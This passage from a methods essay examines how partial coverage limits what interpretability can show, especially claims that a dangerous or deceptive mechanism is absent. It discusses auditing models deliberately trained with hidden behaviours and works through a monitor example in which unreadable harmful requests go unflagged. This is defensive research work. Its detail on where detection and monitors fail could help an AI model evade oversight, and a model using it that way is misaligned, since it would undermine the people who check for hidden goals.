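As shown earlier, partial coverage biases an average by (1 − c)(Q₁ − Q₀). This bias is zero on average if the team chose the covered part at random. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across features, a random sample of 100 features out of 100,000 gives an average score with a standard error of 0.015.

The same sample would give almost no support to a claim that something is absent. If one of the 100,000 features represents something dangerous, the sample has a 0.1% chance of including it. Finding no dangerous features among the 100 would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3,000 of the 100,000 are dangerous.

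### Claims that a mechanism is absent

Suppose a network contains one dangerous mechanism. Let u be the probability that it lies in the covered part, and s the probability that the method detects it there. Then

chance of finding the mechanism = u × s

If coverage is 0.25 and the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, u is 0.25. A method that detects 90% of mechanisms in the covered part would find this mechanism only 22.5% of the time.

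The chance is lower if such mechanisms tend to lie in uncovered parts. If any given uncovered component is k times as likely to contain the mechanism as a covered one, then

u = c / (c + k(1 − c))

With k = 3, u falls to 0.10 and the chance of finding the mechanism falls to 9%. Such a tendency is plausible because attribution graphs may fail most often on unusual prompts.

A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability that its target is present, just as a negative test result lowers the estimated probability of disease. The next table shows by how much, assuming that the method never gives a false alarm.

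| Where the mechanism might be | Chance of finding it | Probability it exists: 10% before the search | Probability it exists: 50% before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often in uncovered parts (k = 3) | 9% | 9.2% after | 47.6% after |
| Equally likely anywhere | 22.5% | 7.9% after | 43.7% after |
| Anywhere, with full coverage | 90% | 1.1% after | 9.1% after |

With 25% coverage, an unsuccessful search hardly changes the probability that the model contains what was searched for. Nanda (2025) asks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

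The formula partly answers Nanda's question. To lower the probability that a mechanism is present from 10% to 1%, a search needs about a 91% chance of finding it if it is there. A method with a 90% detection rate would fall short even with full coverage.

Repeating the same search would help little, because the chance of success could never exceed 25%, the share of the network that the method covers. Adding different methods is more promising. If each had a 22.5% chance of finding the mechanism and their failures were independent, two methods together would find it 40% of the time and nine about 90% of the time. But methods developed on similar text may well fail in the same places.

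Low coverage matters less if the mechanism involves many components and finding any one of them would expose it. If there are five components, each with an independent 22.5% chance of detection, the search has a 72% chance of finding at least one. If it must find all five, its chance of success is less than 0.1%.

One reader of Nanda's post suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of the model that people understand. If that part were 99.9% of the model, a deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1% would never run. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they target. Another objection was that a reconstruction could carry unexplained information in the exact values of its activations. The suggestion is sound in principle, but current tools are far from making it possible.

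A team can also estimate its chance of success directly by auditing models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a benchmark, and AI agents given their descriptions did better than the baselines. If auditors found the planted behaviour in 36 of 40 models, the estimated chance would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 76–97%. This figure already reflects coverage, because the planted mechanism could be anywhere in the network. It may still be too optimistic if planted behaviours are easier to find than accidental ones, a form of spectrum bias.

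### When accuracy on the covered part is enough

A method that explains half of a network's features well and leaves the rest blank can be more useful than one that explains every feature but is often wrong. Machine-learning researchers call it "selective prediction" when a system can decline to answer.

Let g be 1 when the method answers and 0 when it abstains, and let e be 1 when its answer would be wrong and 0 when it would be right. Then

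coverage = E[g]

selective error = E[g × e] / E[g]

Selective error is 1 − Q₁ in the earlier notation. Most methods can rank their answers by confidence, so researchers can vary the level of confidence at which the method answers and plot error against coverage. These invented results come from two methods tested on the same features:

| Coverage | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
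| 25% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 7% | 9% |
| 75% | 12% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 15% |

Method A is better for someone who needs a small set of reliable explanations, and method B for someone who needs to explain most of the network. Method A's 4% error at 25% coverage is a fair result, but reporting the error without the coverage would be misleading. To plot error at every level of coverage, researchers must make each method answer even when it would normally abstain.

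This defence of selective scores holds under two conditions. First, the user must be able to see when the method abstains. A blank entry in a catalogue of features is easy to notice, but a monitoring system might treat an input it cannot read as harmless. Suppose a monitor can read 700 of 1,000 harmful requests and catches 90% of those. If it lets the other 300 through, it catches 63% of all harmful requests. If it sends them to human reviewers who also catch 90%, the total rises to 90%. The reviewers would also have to check any harmless requests the monitor couldn't read. If it couldn't read 5% of a million harmless requests, they would have 50,000 more to check.

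Second, researchers must fix the rule for abstaining before they see the scores. Otherwise they may keep explanations that scored well by luck, which leads to the regression to the mean described earlier. A rule based on the method's own confidence avoids this error if they do not choose the cut-off using the same test results.

### Whether high scores predict usefulness

Even a score with full coverage may not show how useful a feature is. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares explanation scores with the results of steering. In steering, researchers strengthen a feature while a model writes, to change its output. The study used 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. For each autoencoder, the team scored explanations of 1,000 features and tested steering with 100 of them. A judge model rated whether the altered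 text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

The team compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. If there were no ties, this would mean that the autoencoder with the better explanation score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the autoencoders with the fewest active features, about 50 per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative result could easily be due to chance.

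A weak relationship makes sense, because explanation scores concern when a feature fires, while steering depends on how the feature affects the output. A high average score is therefore some evidence that an autoencoder will be useful for steering, but a poor substitute for testing steering directly.

The team also selected features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 across all tested features and 0.328 across the selected ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. The team tried several subsets for each autoencoder and kept the best, which would inflate the second average if they used the same tests to choose the subset and to score it.

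The paper concludes that the link between explanation scores and usefulness disappears after this selection. But the correlation it reports (−0.069) is between explanation scores and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score after selection. An autoencoder that steers badly before selection can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than the others, so the result doesn't show that explanation scores are irrelevant among the most effective features.

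Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured the usefulness of neurons directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons in open models by what activated each neuron and what it added to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These results show that useful neurons exist and that the selection method can find them, but not how useful a typical neuron is.

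The largest interpretability teams have also changed their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that Anthropic's team was moving from a complete account of models' mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

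That assessment fits the difference between claims that something exists and claims that it is absent. An alarm from an imperfect monitor can lead investigators to a real problem, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Testing usefulness directly does not remove the coverage problem, because checking only the conversations that trigger an alarm still causes verification bias.

### What researchers should report

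Medical researchers have two widely used guides for accuracy studies. STARD, revised in 2015, is a list of what to report, including a diagram of how many patients reached each stage of the study and an account of inconclusive results. QUADAS is a tool for judging the risk of bias in published studies. Its current version is Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues' *QUADAS-3* (2026).

Two changes in QUADAS-3 would suit interpretability particularly well. First, reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. An interpretability paper may report an explanation score, a reconstruction error and a steering result, each with different coverage, so a single verdict would hide those differences. Second, reviewers start by describing an ideal study of the question, then compare the actual study with it. According to the University of Bristol, which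 hosts the tool's website, reviewers must also draw a flow diagram for every study they assess.

A guideline does not guarantee good reporting. STARD already called for an account of inconclusive results when Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies reported them adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. For interpretability research, a request for specific numbers would therefore work better than general advice to discuss exclusions.

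The Minimum Reporting Checklist that van der Ben and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a good start. It covers the text collection, how researchers chose the activating passages, the number of random draws, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. It has no entry for coverage or exclusions, but it needs one. In the team's own data on Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating examples reduced the number of features by 51%.

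The next table combines guidance from medicine and interpretability. Applying the medical items to neural networks is an inference, and the last two rows are also inferences.

| What to report | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| The full population and the weight of each part | The ideal study in QUADAS-3 |
| A flow diagram from the full population to the scored part | STARD and QUADAS-3 |
| The number excluded at each step, with reasons | Shinkins and colleagues |
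| Coverage, by number and by how often features fire | The "yield" of a medical test |
| Results with and without the exclusions | Shinkins and colleagues |
| Whether researchers fixed the filters and cut-offs in advance | *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* |
| Text, choice of passages, draws, explainer and stability | van der Ben and colleagues |
| For existence claims, the number of candidates searched | The problem of multiple comparisons |
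| For absence claims, the detection rate on planted mechanisms | The calculation of u × s |

Shinkins and colleagues give another example of why it is worth reporting results under different rules. In a study that graded MRI scans for torn knee cartilage on a five-point scale, specificity ranged from 47% to 94% depending on which grades counted as positive.

For features, the flow diagram could be a short table like this invented one:

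| Stage | Features | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| All features in the autoencoder | 10,000 | 100% |
| Excluded: fired on too few passages | 1,500 | 1% |
| Excluded: the method gave no explanation | 300 | 9% |
| Excluded: explanation too vague to score | 1,200 | 30% |
| Scored | 7,000 | 60% |

Suppose the scored features have an average balanced accuracy of 0.85, as in the earlier example, or 0.80 when weighted by how often they fire. The team could then report:

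- On the scored features, accuracy was 0.85, with coverage of 70% by number and 60% by firings.
- Counting every excluded feature as no better than chance (0.5), accuracy over all features was 0.745, or 0.68 when weighted by firings.
- With no assumption about the excluded features, unweighted accuracy over all features was between 0.595 and 0.895.

The table also shows where more work would help most. The 1,500 rare features produce only 1% of firings, so they hardly affect a claim about typical use. The 1,200 features with vague explanations produce 30% of them, so the team should follow up a random sample of those features first. A team searching for a rare and dangerous mechanism might sensibly start with the rare features instead.
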